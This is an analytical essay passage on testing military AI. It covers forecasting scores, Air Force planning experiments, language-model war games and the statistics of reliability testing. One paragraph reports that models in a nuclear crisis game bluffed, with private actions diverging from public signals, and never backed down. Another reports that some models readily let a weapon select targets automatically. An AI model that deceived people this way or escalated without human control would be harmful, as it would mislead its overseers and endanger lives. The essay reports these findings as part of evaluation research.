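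Secret information may matter less than one would expect for forecasting broad questions about world affairs. Mentat's *The forecasting gap, in Brier points*, a weak source because it is a page on an anonymous website, repeats a claim that superforecasters once beat intelligence analysts with classified access by about 30 per cent. Even if that is right, superforecasters are unlikely to have the same advantage in predicting where artillery will be tomorrow.

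Commanders also ask conditional questions, such as "What will the enemy do if we blow up the bridge?" *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the kinds of question where nobody yet knows how far AI forecasters' skill carries over. They are also hard to score, because if the commander leaves the bridge standing, nobody can check the forecast.

Intelligence agencies could answer some of these questions by testing models on old cases from their own files whose outcomes never became public. Famous cases are less suitable because the models have been trained on accounts of what happened, such as how the 1973 Arab-Israeli war began. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites evidence that telling a model to forget what it knows doesn't reproduce real ignorance. Agencies could also give analysts and models the same live questions, with the same classified reports and the same deadline.

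### Reliability and fit

Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues that this kind of scoring suits only some parts of analysis. He calls a system reliable if tests have shown that it gives accurate, repeatable results in the conditions where its users expect to use it. He thinks reliability is a good enough basis for trusting software that classifies objects, describes current conditions or summarises information, but a poor basis for trusting predictions and assessments of enemy intent, which people may be unable to check even afterwards.

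This rests on a distinction Pfaff takes from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data and computing power can bring closer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. For mysteries, Pfaff would ask about the "fit" of the whole staff with its software, meaning whether together they notice what is relevant, produce plausible explanations, and revise them when events turn out differently. He rejects treating a model as a staff officer whose estimates are either accurate or not. Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer whose paper is also called *Trust but Verify*, does nearly the opposite, treating models as junior lieutenants and ranking them by weighted test scores.

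Pfaff is right that a single outcome can't show whether a forecast was good. If a model gives an attack a 30 per cent chance and the attack comes, 30 per cent may still have been a sound estimate. But over 200 forecasts of 30 per cent, about 60 of the events should happen, and if 120 do, the forecasts were too low. Pfaff's analogy also depends on counting successes, because he writes that predators need to catch only enough of what they chase to survive, and "enough" is a success rate. Without a success rate, a staff could call its software a good fit simply because everybody liked working with it.

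Forecasting scores can still mislead. A staff can often replace a mystery, such as what a brigade's general intends, with a puzzle, such as whether the brigade will cross the river by Friday. But if a model correctly warns of the crossing and the general calls it off because the defenders reinforce the bank, the forecast counts as a false alarm. Average scores are also a bad guide to rare events. A forecaster who gives an attack no chance on each of 1,000 days, and is wrong on one of them, earns a Brier score of 0.001. That is far better than the superforecasters' 0.081, but the forecasts are useless as warnings.

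Pfaff may also judge summaries too favorably. A forecast with a date can be checked easily once that date arrives, but checking a summary requires someone to read the reports behind it, which is the work the software was supposed to save. A unit could have an analyst do this for a random one in 20 summaries. Otherwise, it may have a better record of how well its software predicts enemy actions than of how well it summarizes reports.

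## Trials of course-of-action planning

A staff can find some faults in a plan before anyone carries it out. If a bomber lacks the fuel to reach its target and return, the plan will fail whatever the enemy does. Testers can therefore score part of planning much as they score target identification, by checking each plan and counting how many pass. It is far harder to test whether a plan that passes is the best available, because nobody sees how the rejected plans would have turned out.

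### What a planning tool receives and produces

Most of the publicly available figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. They bring together software developers, mostly from private companies, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), the battle managers first work through a scenario with the tools they use at their home stations, which gives the Air Force a baseline. The developers watch, write software to help, and try it out with the battle managers in similar scenarios.

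The Air Force divides command and control into 52 small decisions, and each of the 2025 experiments tested one of them. DASH-2, in July, tested choosing the best weapon system to destroy a target. DASH-3, in September, tested building a plan around such a choice. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Deb Henley explains that the software starts from a list of desired effects and the weapons matched to them, then adds whatever else each action needs while it is under way. Henley writes for the public affairs office of the Air Force wing that hosts the experiments. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, gives the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions. Each approach carries its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling, surveillance, cyber operations or attacks on air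 defences.

A planning tool needs the commander's goals, the available aircraft and weapons, the fuel and time they have, and the acceptable level of risk. In DASH-3 the briefing ran to about 20 pages, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. It included spreadsheets with each missile's and jammer's chance of defeating a given target. The tool returns a list of plans and may rank them.

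The Air Force calls a plan that passes its checks "viable and tactically valid". Henley doesn't define the phrase, but reports in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* that Ohlund's predecessor, Colonel Christopher Cannon, came close to defining it at an earlier event in 2024. Cannon wanted software to consider every option that was "physically possible and tactically sound". Suppose a target is 900 kilometres away and an aircraft can fly 1,500 kilometres on full tanks. Because the round trip is 1,800 kilometres, a strike is physically possible only if a tanker can refuel the aircraft on the way and the weapon can damage the target. It is tactically sound only if, among other things, the tanker stays clear of enemy missiles. A computer can calculate the fuel needed, but a person has to judge how close the tanker may fly to a missile battery.

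### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

In DASH-2, staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to figures Major General Robert Claude gave reporters. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software was about 400 times faster, based on about 320 seconds per plan for staff and 0.8 seconds for the software.

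The arithmetic is right, but it measures the rate at which plans are produced, and a commander may care more about how long it takes to get a plan. That wait fell from 16 minutes to eight seconds, a factor of 120. Ohlund gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), saying the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. That speedup may include time that people spent reading and choosing, though he didn't say so.

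If a battle manager needs a minute to check each of the ten plans, the whole job takes just over ten minutes instead of 16, which is only about 1.6 times faster, or five times faster per plan.

The plans did need checking. The general said that they "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. A reviewer would need to know about both the weapon and the weather to notice that mistake.

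The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, writes that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. Both statements can be true, because software can match human staff and still often be wrong if the staff are often wrong too. But Henley gives no error rate for the human teams, so nobody outside the Air Force can check the claim of parity. The only rate she gives is for a single tool, whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time. She adds a projection that one change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

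Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 1,800 of every 6,000 would be unusable. No battle manager would read them all, so the overall share of valid plans matters less than the share among the few ranked highest, which Henley doesn't give.

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the DASH experiments, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. A person would have considered the weather without being told to. As with the detector that fails only in snow, users who know about the gap can work around it, in this case by checking every plan against the weather.

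### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

In DASH-3, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. Ohlund's team also saw no invented facts in the output. The claim that software planned better as well as faster is much stronger than the claim made for DASH-2.

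The Air Force's choice of problems explains part of the gap. Some were standard, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, while others were more obscure, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that his team deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, gave them an hour, and put them under pressure. Most of the operators knew air operations best, and one airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The 48 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often a trained staff produces a viable plan in its normal work, though it may be a fair guide to the first days of a war against a major power, when much would be unfamiliar.

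The people and the software received the same 20 pages, but the people often forgot or misremembered details. A plan has to get many details right, so even a low error rate on each one can make many plans unviable. If viability depends on ten independent conditions, a staff that gets each one right 93 per cent of the time will produce viable plans only 48 per cent of the time (0.93¹⁰), while software that gets each one right 99.7 per cent of the time will do so 97 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, the human teams were much more competent than their score suggests, and a good reference table might have helped them a lot.

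The best tool's developers had put all the briefing data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into something their software could use. The time of under a minute presumably doesn't include this work. In a war, somebody would have to repeat it whenever the data changed, or the software would have to do it alone. The experiment could have given one group of operators the same prepared data, to show how much of the gap came from preparation.

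The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent is the score for the human teams in general. Henley gives no scores for the other tools. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions", but she was describing how complete the plans seemed to her, not how many passed.

Taking the best score from seven teams' tools inflates the result. If 85 per cent of every tool's plans were viable and the judges marked 20 plans from each, there would be a 74 per cent chance of at least one tool scoring 95 per cent or more. But luck can't explain the whole gap between the best tool and the human teams. If every tool had been only as good as the human teams, the chance of any of them scoring that high would be less than one in 10,000. The Air Force could correct for the inflation by choosing the best tool on one set of problems and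 scoring it on another.

The results also depend on who judged the plans, and Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force did. At the 2024 event, members of the team that runs the programme assessed the software. If they did so again in DASH-3, the experiment's sponsors judged its results. They may well have been fair, but "tactically sound" leaves room for judgement, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. A trial could easily hide each plan's origin by putting them all in the same format.

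How much freedom judges have also affects how consistent they are. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had AI models judge 378 moves from a scripted exercise, with the dice rolls fixed so that only the ruling could change an outcome. Running the same judge again changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when the judge could adjust a difficulty taken from a rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the difficulty freely. Epstein did not measure which rulings were right, and human officers may be more or less consistent than these models. Inconsistency on this scale could hardly account for the difference between 48 and 97 per cent, but it could change which of several good tools ranked first.

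DASH-3 also didn't fully test the weakness that the general described after DASH-2. The simulation could not incorporate weather properly, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore score 97 per cent and still propose sending an infrared weapon into cloud.

These objections reduce the software's advantage, but the best tools probably still produce viable plans more often than people do when the problem is unfamiliar, time is short and someone has put the data in order. Ohlund praised the software for improving the quality of plans as well as the speed of planning, but he also told Breaking Defense that the comparison with people came with caveats. He said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

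### The 2026 experiments

In a May 2026 Air Force trial, software tools from different companies proposed actions against a target, matched weapons to it and built plans, each passing its results to the next. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the software they completed five or six. Some of this large gain may have come from practice, since the team had also had a week to get used to the work. DASH-1 had a similar problem because its staff ran a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. If half the teams had used the software first, the Air Force could have separated its effect from that of practice.

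Joining tools also lets errors build up. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and none corrects the others, the final plan will be right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends matched the previous successes but his team was still analysing the data (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

Another DASH followed in July. Veteran operators from the host squadron wrote the scenarios, which included changes to the rules of engagement during the exercise. Ohlund said in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley gives no viability rates for either 2026 event, so the DASH-3 figures appear to be the latest public ones on the quality of the plans. They will also be harder to update, because a count of viable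 plans becomes less informative as the problems become more ambiguous.

### Why viable does not mean best

Suppose a commander wants a bridge destroyed and has two plans. A cruise missile could hit it in 20 minutes, but the force has only six left. Two bombers could do it in three hours, at some risk to their crews. Both plans pass every check. The better choice depends on how soon the enemy will cross, what other targets will need a cruise missile next week, and how the commander weighs the crews' lives against those two concerns.

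*MA-Bench* (2026) tests mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out what its orders require before it draws up courses of action. The test doesn't require one right answer. Experts list the conclusions that a sound analysis must reach, along with the evidence for each and the consequences of missing it. A model's score depends on how many of these conclusions it reaches, regardless of wording or layout. This is fairer than comparing the analysis with a single reference answer, but it can't show which of two analyses is better if both reach every conclusion on the list.

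To rank viable plans, software must estimate how each would turn out. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the Swedish Defence Research Agency for a mechanised battalion that is already fighting. The method generates thousands of alternatives, estimates their outcomes from the balance of forces and the types of attack and defence, and keeps searching for better ones as the battle changes. The estimates of who wins and how fast units advance come from field manuals. If those manuals predate cheap attack drones, the software will rank thousands of plans by outdated rules.

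Planners built on language models rely less on explicit rules. COA-GPT, by Goecks and colleagues, puts military doctrine into the model's prompt and accepts a mission as text or images. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), it returns courses of action within seconds. A plan from such a system may follow doctrine closely and read well but still fail against the enemy, and testers can easily overlook the difference.

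*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) tests ways of generating an enemy's responses to a fixed plan in 50 invented scenarios, from air-defence attacks to humanitarian evacuations. One of its two scores comes from a rubric that covers points of doctrine such as clear objectives, supply and timing. The other comes from a simple Lanchester-style combat model, which relates each side's losses to the other's strength. But the model adjusts each side's strength partly by how well its plan follows doctrine. A plan that follows doctrine closely therefore gets extra combat power, so the second score is not independent evidence that the plan would win. The paper describes both measures as limited.

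Generating enemy responses is still an improvement, because the best plan depends on what the enemy expects. If both sides used similar software, each might predict the other's highest-ranked plan, and a commander might do better with a lower-ranked one. Evaluators can test for this with a war game against a capable opponent, but not with a checklist.

### Language models and experts in war games

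The most direct comparison with experts, though now rather old, is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulating such teams played the same war game. Players advised the US president on a crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group. They first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

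The game offered 21 possible actions. For 16 of them, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. These counts don't measure skill, because the researchers designed the game so that no action was best, and agreeing with experts is not the same as giving good advice. GPT-3.5, which matched the experts on the most actions, was the oldest and weakest of the three models. The differences are more informative. Compared with the experts, all three models were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon pick targets automatically.

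The simulated teams were also poor stand-ins for people because their discussions lacked real disagreement, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A staff that used such models to play an enemy general might learn little about how that particular general would act.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Over 21 games, the models bluffed and reasoned about each other's beliefs. None ever chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing badly.

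Payne's results also show how much a model's performance can depend on the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 when there was no deadline and lost all three when there was one. Six games are too few to measure either model's ability, and the scenarios differed in more than the deadline. Even so, a buyer who had tested these models only in open-ended games would have picked Claude Sonnet 4, which won all of its open-ended games but only a third of its games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. The tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether models match or outperform experts.

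### The same question, asked 20 times

A planner built on a language model may give different advice each time someone asks. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, adapted the Taiwan war game to measure this. They asked five models to recommend a course of action, took 20 answers to the same prompt, and compared every pair.

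Their measure of difference runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores, they altered some ordinary texts. Swapping in synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning. By this standard, no two answers from any of the models agreed, and some recommendations had almost nothing in common.

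Part of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Even with temperature set to zero, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice from most of the models by more than the randomness had. Two officers who describe the same crisis in different words may therefore get different plans, and they won't know unless they compare them.

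All five models are now out of date, and newer ones may be more consistent. Variation is not always a fault. Two human staffs would also write different plans for the same crisis, though the experiment did not measure how different, and the DASH organisers wanted a wide range of options. Variation becomes a problem when a staff sees one answer and assumes that the model would give it every time. The staff can check this before acting by asking the question 20 times in several wordings. If 12 answers send the carrier group forward and eight pull it back, the staff will know that the model's answers are inconsistent and do not settle the question.

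## What a limited number of tests can show about rare failures and predictability

A planning model that gives a bad answer one time in ten still has a 12 per cent chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake (0.9²⁰). A staff that asks it 20 questions and likes every answer therefore cannot confidently rule out an error rate that high. The same calculation applies to any system that either succeeds or fails at each use, and can be used to work out how many tests are needed to support a claim that failures are rare.

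### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a system fails with probability p at each use, it gets through n uses in a row without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to rule out a failure rate of p usually run enough trials that a system this bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

If a system passes 299 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in under 1 per cent of uses. As a rough guide, after n trials without a failure, testers can rule out failure rates above 3/n with the same confidence.

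| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures to expect in 13,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,300 |
| 5% | 59 | 650 |
| 1% | 299 | 130 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 or 2 |

The last column uses the Pentagon's figure for the number of targets Maven helped strike in the war with Iran. The rates are illustrative, and Maven's actual error rate could be higher or lower than any of them.

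Few operators see enough outputs to learn much about rare failures. An operator who has seen 50 correct outputs and no wrong ones can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 5.8 per cent. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, about 95 of every 100 operators who have used the system 50 times will never have seen it fail. Yet over 1,000 uses there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Failures can therefore occur regularly across a force even though nearly all its operators have never seen one.

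After a single failure, testers need more trials to support the same claim. One failure in 3,000 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.16 per cent. To claim a rate under 0.1 per cent despite that failure, testers need about 4,740 trials in all.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 per cent confidence" usually means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the system would complete the tests without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the system is good enough. The difference matters when most candidates are bad. Suppose vendors offer 100 systems, of which 90 fail in 1 per cent of uses and ten never fail. After 299 trials each, the ten good ones pass and so do four or five of the bad ones, so nearly a third of the systems that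 passed are bad.

### Telling two scores apart

Comparing software with people also takes more cases than one might expect. If their true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, each side needs about this many cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference where none exists to 5 per cent, and using 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. A trial needs about 490 cases per side to show that software with 90 per cent accuracy is better than analysts with 84 per cent, but only about 50 per side to detect the much wider gap between Maven's 60 per cent and the analysts' 84 per cent. Giving both sides the same images usually reduces the number needed, because neither side can then get an easier set by luck.

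If a trial compares recall, the share of real targets that a system detects, only real targets count as test cases. If launchers make up 1 per cent of vehicles, testers need footage of about 49,000 vehicles to get 490 launchers, unless they set out launchers of their own.

### When trials don't count

These numbers depend on three assumptions: the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the test cases come from the conditions of use. A single vendor update can break the second, and the other two can fail even if the software doesn't change.

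Tests on video can easily produce trials that are not independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 299 frames in about ten seconds, but if the recogniser handles the first frame correctly, it will probably handle the rest correctly too, so those frames are closer to one trial than to 299.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one failure makes another more likely. In this model, a system that fails in 1 per cent of uses, with a 90 per cent chance that each failure is followed by another, has a 73 per cent chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. If the trials were independent, the chance would be 5 per cent. The system's failures come in runs of ten on average, with long stretches without failure between them, so testers would need nearly ten times as many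 trials to rule out such a system with the same confidence.

Salako and Zhao also found that more trials without a failure can eventually make a cautious assessor less confident in a system's reliability. Their assessor starts with a small suspicion that results are correlated. As the run of successes grows, it becomes more plausible that something other than reliability explains it, such as tests that are too easy or an answer key that misses failures. This result comes from assuming the worst that the assessor's beliefs allow, so it doesn't mean that long records without failures are generally a bad sign. But a tester who has seen 10,000 successes and no failures should probably check the answer key before running another 10,000 trials.

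Test cases can also come from an environment unlike the one where the system will be used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to measure one environment's "stress" to predict reliability in another. Maven's poor results in the Philippines are what one would expect from this. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, treats it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unexpected ways.

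An enemy who looks for rare failures can make them more common in battle than they were in random tests. Suppose a certain pattern of netting hides a tank from the software and appears in one of every 10,000 test images. Testers may never see it, and if they do, they will count it as a failure rate of 0.01 per cent. Once the enemy discovers the pattern, they may put it on every tank.

### Why nobody can test their way to one in a billion

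Some systems need failure rates far below anything in the table. For civil airliners, regulators ask that catastrophic failures be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar rate. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

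Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. They argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify even odds on the next thousand, but only a 10 per cent chance of getting through the next 9,000. Justifying even odds on a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

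Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In test data from a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure was 3.6 times longer after the 130th failure than after the 40th, but reaching the 130th failure took nearly 12 times as much running time as reaching the 40th. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, leaving those that rarely cause failures, and a fix can also add a new fault.

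Engineers can't easily avoid the problem by combining several systems, either. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

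The same problem arises when a person checks software's output. If the software gets 5 per cent of images wrong and an analyst gets 16 per cent wrong, both will be wrong on 0.8 per cent of images if their errors are independent. But if both tend to fail on the same blurred images, the figure could be as high as 5 per cent. Adding a human check can still help a lot, but multiplying the two error rates may understate how often both fail at once, so that rate needs to be measured.

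How much this matters for military AI depends on the job. A few hundred good trials would reveal a great deal about a recogniser that misses one tank in six, because its failures are far more common than one in a billion. The argument applies most strongly when software acts without a person checking each output and one mistake could kill many people. Even then, armed forces may accept more risk than airlines do. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy is also more likely to fail.

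Between these extremes, testing can support useful reliability estimates. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), written at Britain's defence science laboratory, Ashmore argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini also object to the idea of a universal limit. In a 2011 retrospective, they complained that people credited them with a fixed one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had only shown how much evidence each claim needs.

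### Prior evidence, simulation and staged use

One reply is that testers usually have some evidence before testing begins. They may know how the system was designed, and may have verified parts of it. Zhao and colleagues show how such prior knowledge changes the amount of testing needed for self-driving cars. By a standard calculation, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. Assessors who are already 90 per cent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers need only 69 million miles, while those who are only 10 per cent confident of this need 476 million.

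The savings also apply to less demanding claims. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses needs about 830 clean trials, on Zhao and colleagues' formula, to claim a rate under 0.1 per cent. One who is only 10 per cent sure needs about 5,700. (Zhao and colleagues use a different meaning of confidence here, an actual probability that the claim is true, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 2,995 in the table.)

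The conclusion then depends on whether the prior confidence is justified. For cars, that confidence could come from simple safety functions, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can check by conventional methods. Software that blocks any strike inside a marked no-strike zone might be similar, though it would depend on the map being accurate. Engineers can verify much less about the neural network that recognises vehicles. A developer's good record is not enough either. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a one-in-12 chance that a method will fail on its next project if it has succeeded on all ten previous ones and nothing else is known.

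Evidence from one place also counts for less in another. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that moves to a second city after completing its 69 million miles in the first. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs another 19 million clean miles there. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor had strong direct evidence about the car's safety in the first city but has only a comparison for the second. Cautious assumptions push these numbers up, but a force moving a recogniser from desert to jungle would struggle to justify even 80 per cent confidence that the jungle is no harder for it.

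Simulation is a good way to avoid the cost of real trials, because a computer can run millions of simulated ones and testers can choose to simulate rare conditions. If it snows on 2 per cent of missions, testers who pick missions at random need about 15,000 to get 299 in snow. In a simulator, they can run 299 snowy missions and give the results a weight of 2 per cent when they calculate the overall failure rate.

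Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can work for systems that make few decisions. A system that handles one input a day could meet their one-in-a-billion standard after about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. But someone also has to check each answer, which can take much longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They still doubt whether the simulator is realistic and whether the test can correctly judge the system's outputs. If the simulated tanks never carry netting, a million runs without a failure are no better evidence of how the system handles netting than a single run.

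Staged use starts with a few copies of a system in limited conditions and expands if nothing goes wrong. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the problem this responds to: only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is a reason against large-scale use. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how much longer a system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, and they extend that period as the system keeps running without mishaps. This avoids having to prove a tiny failure rate in advance.

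By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 9,000 hours without failure has a 90 per cent chance of running for the next 1,000 without one. One unit would take about six weeks of continuous running to use those 1,000 hours, while 100 units would take ten hours, so a force that expands quickly will soon be operating beyond what its evidence supports. If use expands in stages that each carry a 10 per cent risk of failure, it takes about seven failure-free stages to double the total hours, and the chance of a failure somewhere along the way is about 50 per cent. Better prior evidence would allow faster expansion.

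Staged use also requires somebody to notice failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that when a car brakes and nothing bad happens, this doesn't show it needed to brake. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked. Similarly, the fact that a vehicle was destroyed is poor evidence that it was a launcher. Careful expansion in peacetime also provides little evidence about how the system will perform in the first week that an enemy tries to fool it.

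### Random errors and snow

None of these calculations distinguishes a system whose failures users can foresee from one whose failures they can't. If the two recognisers described earlier each label 950 of 1,000 images correctly, the calculations give the same results for both, even though one errs at random and the other always fails in snow but nowhere else.

If the unit sends the 50 snow images to an analyst who gets 84 per cent of them right, the number of correct answers rises to 992. Nobody knows which images the other recogniser got wrong, so the unit could only send the analyst 50 images at random. On average that would lower the total slightly, to about 945, because the analyst is less accurate than the software.

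Repeated photographs can reduce random errors. If the software has an independent 5 per cent chance of error on each photograph of a vehicle, the unit can take three photographs and go with the majority result, which reduces the error rate to about 0.7 per cent. This would not help with a vehicle in snow, because the software would make the same mistake on all three photographs.

The snow problem is therefore easier to manage than random errors only if the unit knows about it and has enough analysts. In a month when 60 per cent of images show snow, the accuracy of the recogniser that fails in snow drops to 40 per cent, while the other recogniser stays at 95 per cent. If the testers worked only in summer, the recogniser that fails in snow would pass all 299 trials, and they would report with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in under 1 per cent of uses. The recogniser with random errors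 would almost certainly fail at least one trial, so a buyer relying on these results would choose the one that fails in snow.

### Measuring predictability

Variation between runs is the easiest part of predictability to measure, because testers only have to repeat or reword an input, as in the Taiwan war game. But a system can be consistently wrong, like the recogniser that fails in snow. Repeats also don't count as new trials. If testers run 15 scenarios 20 times each and the system passes all 300 runs, they may have learned little more about new scenarios than if they had run each scenario once. Fifteen passes rule out only failure rates above about 18 per cent.

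Testers measure how well calibrated a system's confidence scores are by grouping its outputs by stated confidence and comparing that confidence with the share of each group that was right. Suppose a recogniser marks 800 detections "95 per cent" and 760 of them, or 95 per cent, are right, so the gap is zero. It marks another 200 "70 per cent" and only 100 are right, a gap of 20 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of detections, is four points.

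A low average gap between confidence and accuracy can still mislead. If the recogniser that fails in snow marks every image "95 per cent", it will look perfectly calibrated on the 1,000 images, because 950 are right. But its score in snow is also 95 per cent, and there it is always wrong. If the recogniser with random errors did the same, it could be well calibrated too, but its scores would not help anyone find the errors. Useful scores have to be lower on the images the system gets wrong, and testers need to check this separately in each condition.

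Breaking down results by condition would show the snow problem directly. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) warn that a target recogniser may do very well in clear weather but fail in fog or against camouflage, and that a single field demonstration may miss this. Salako and Muhammad want testers to record the conditions for every decision, such as a dry city street in daylight, at a given speed and software version.

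They also recommend that assessors count false alarms and misses separately. They show that an assessor who knows only the total number of failures can end up too confident, even when trying to be cautious. The two kinds of failure also have different consequences, since a false alarm may waste an analyst's time if the analyst catches it, while a miss can leave a launcher free to fire.

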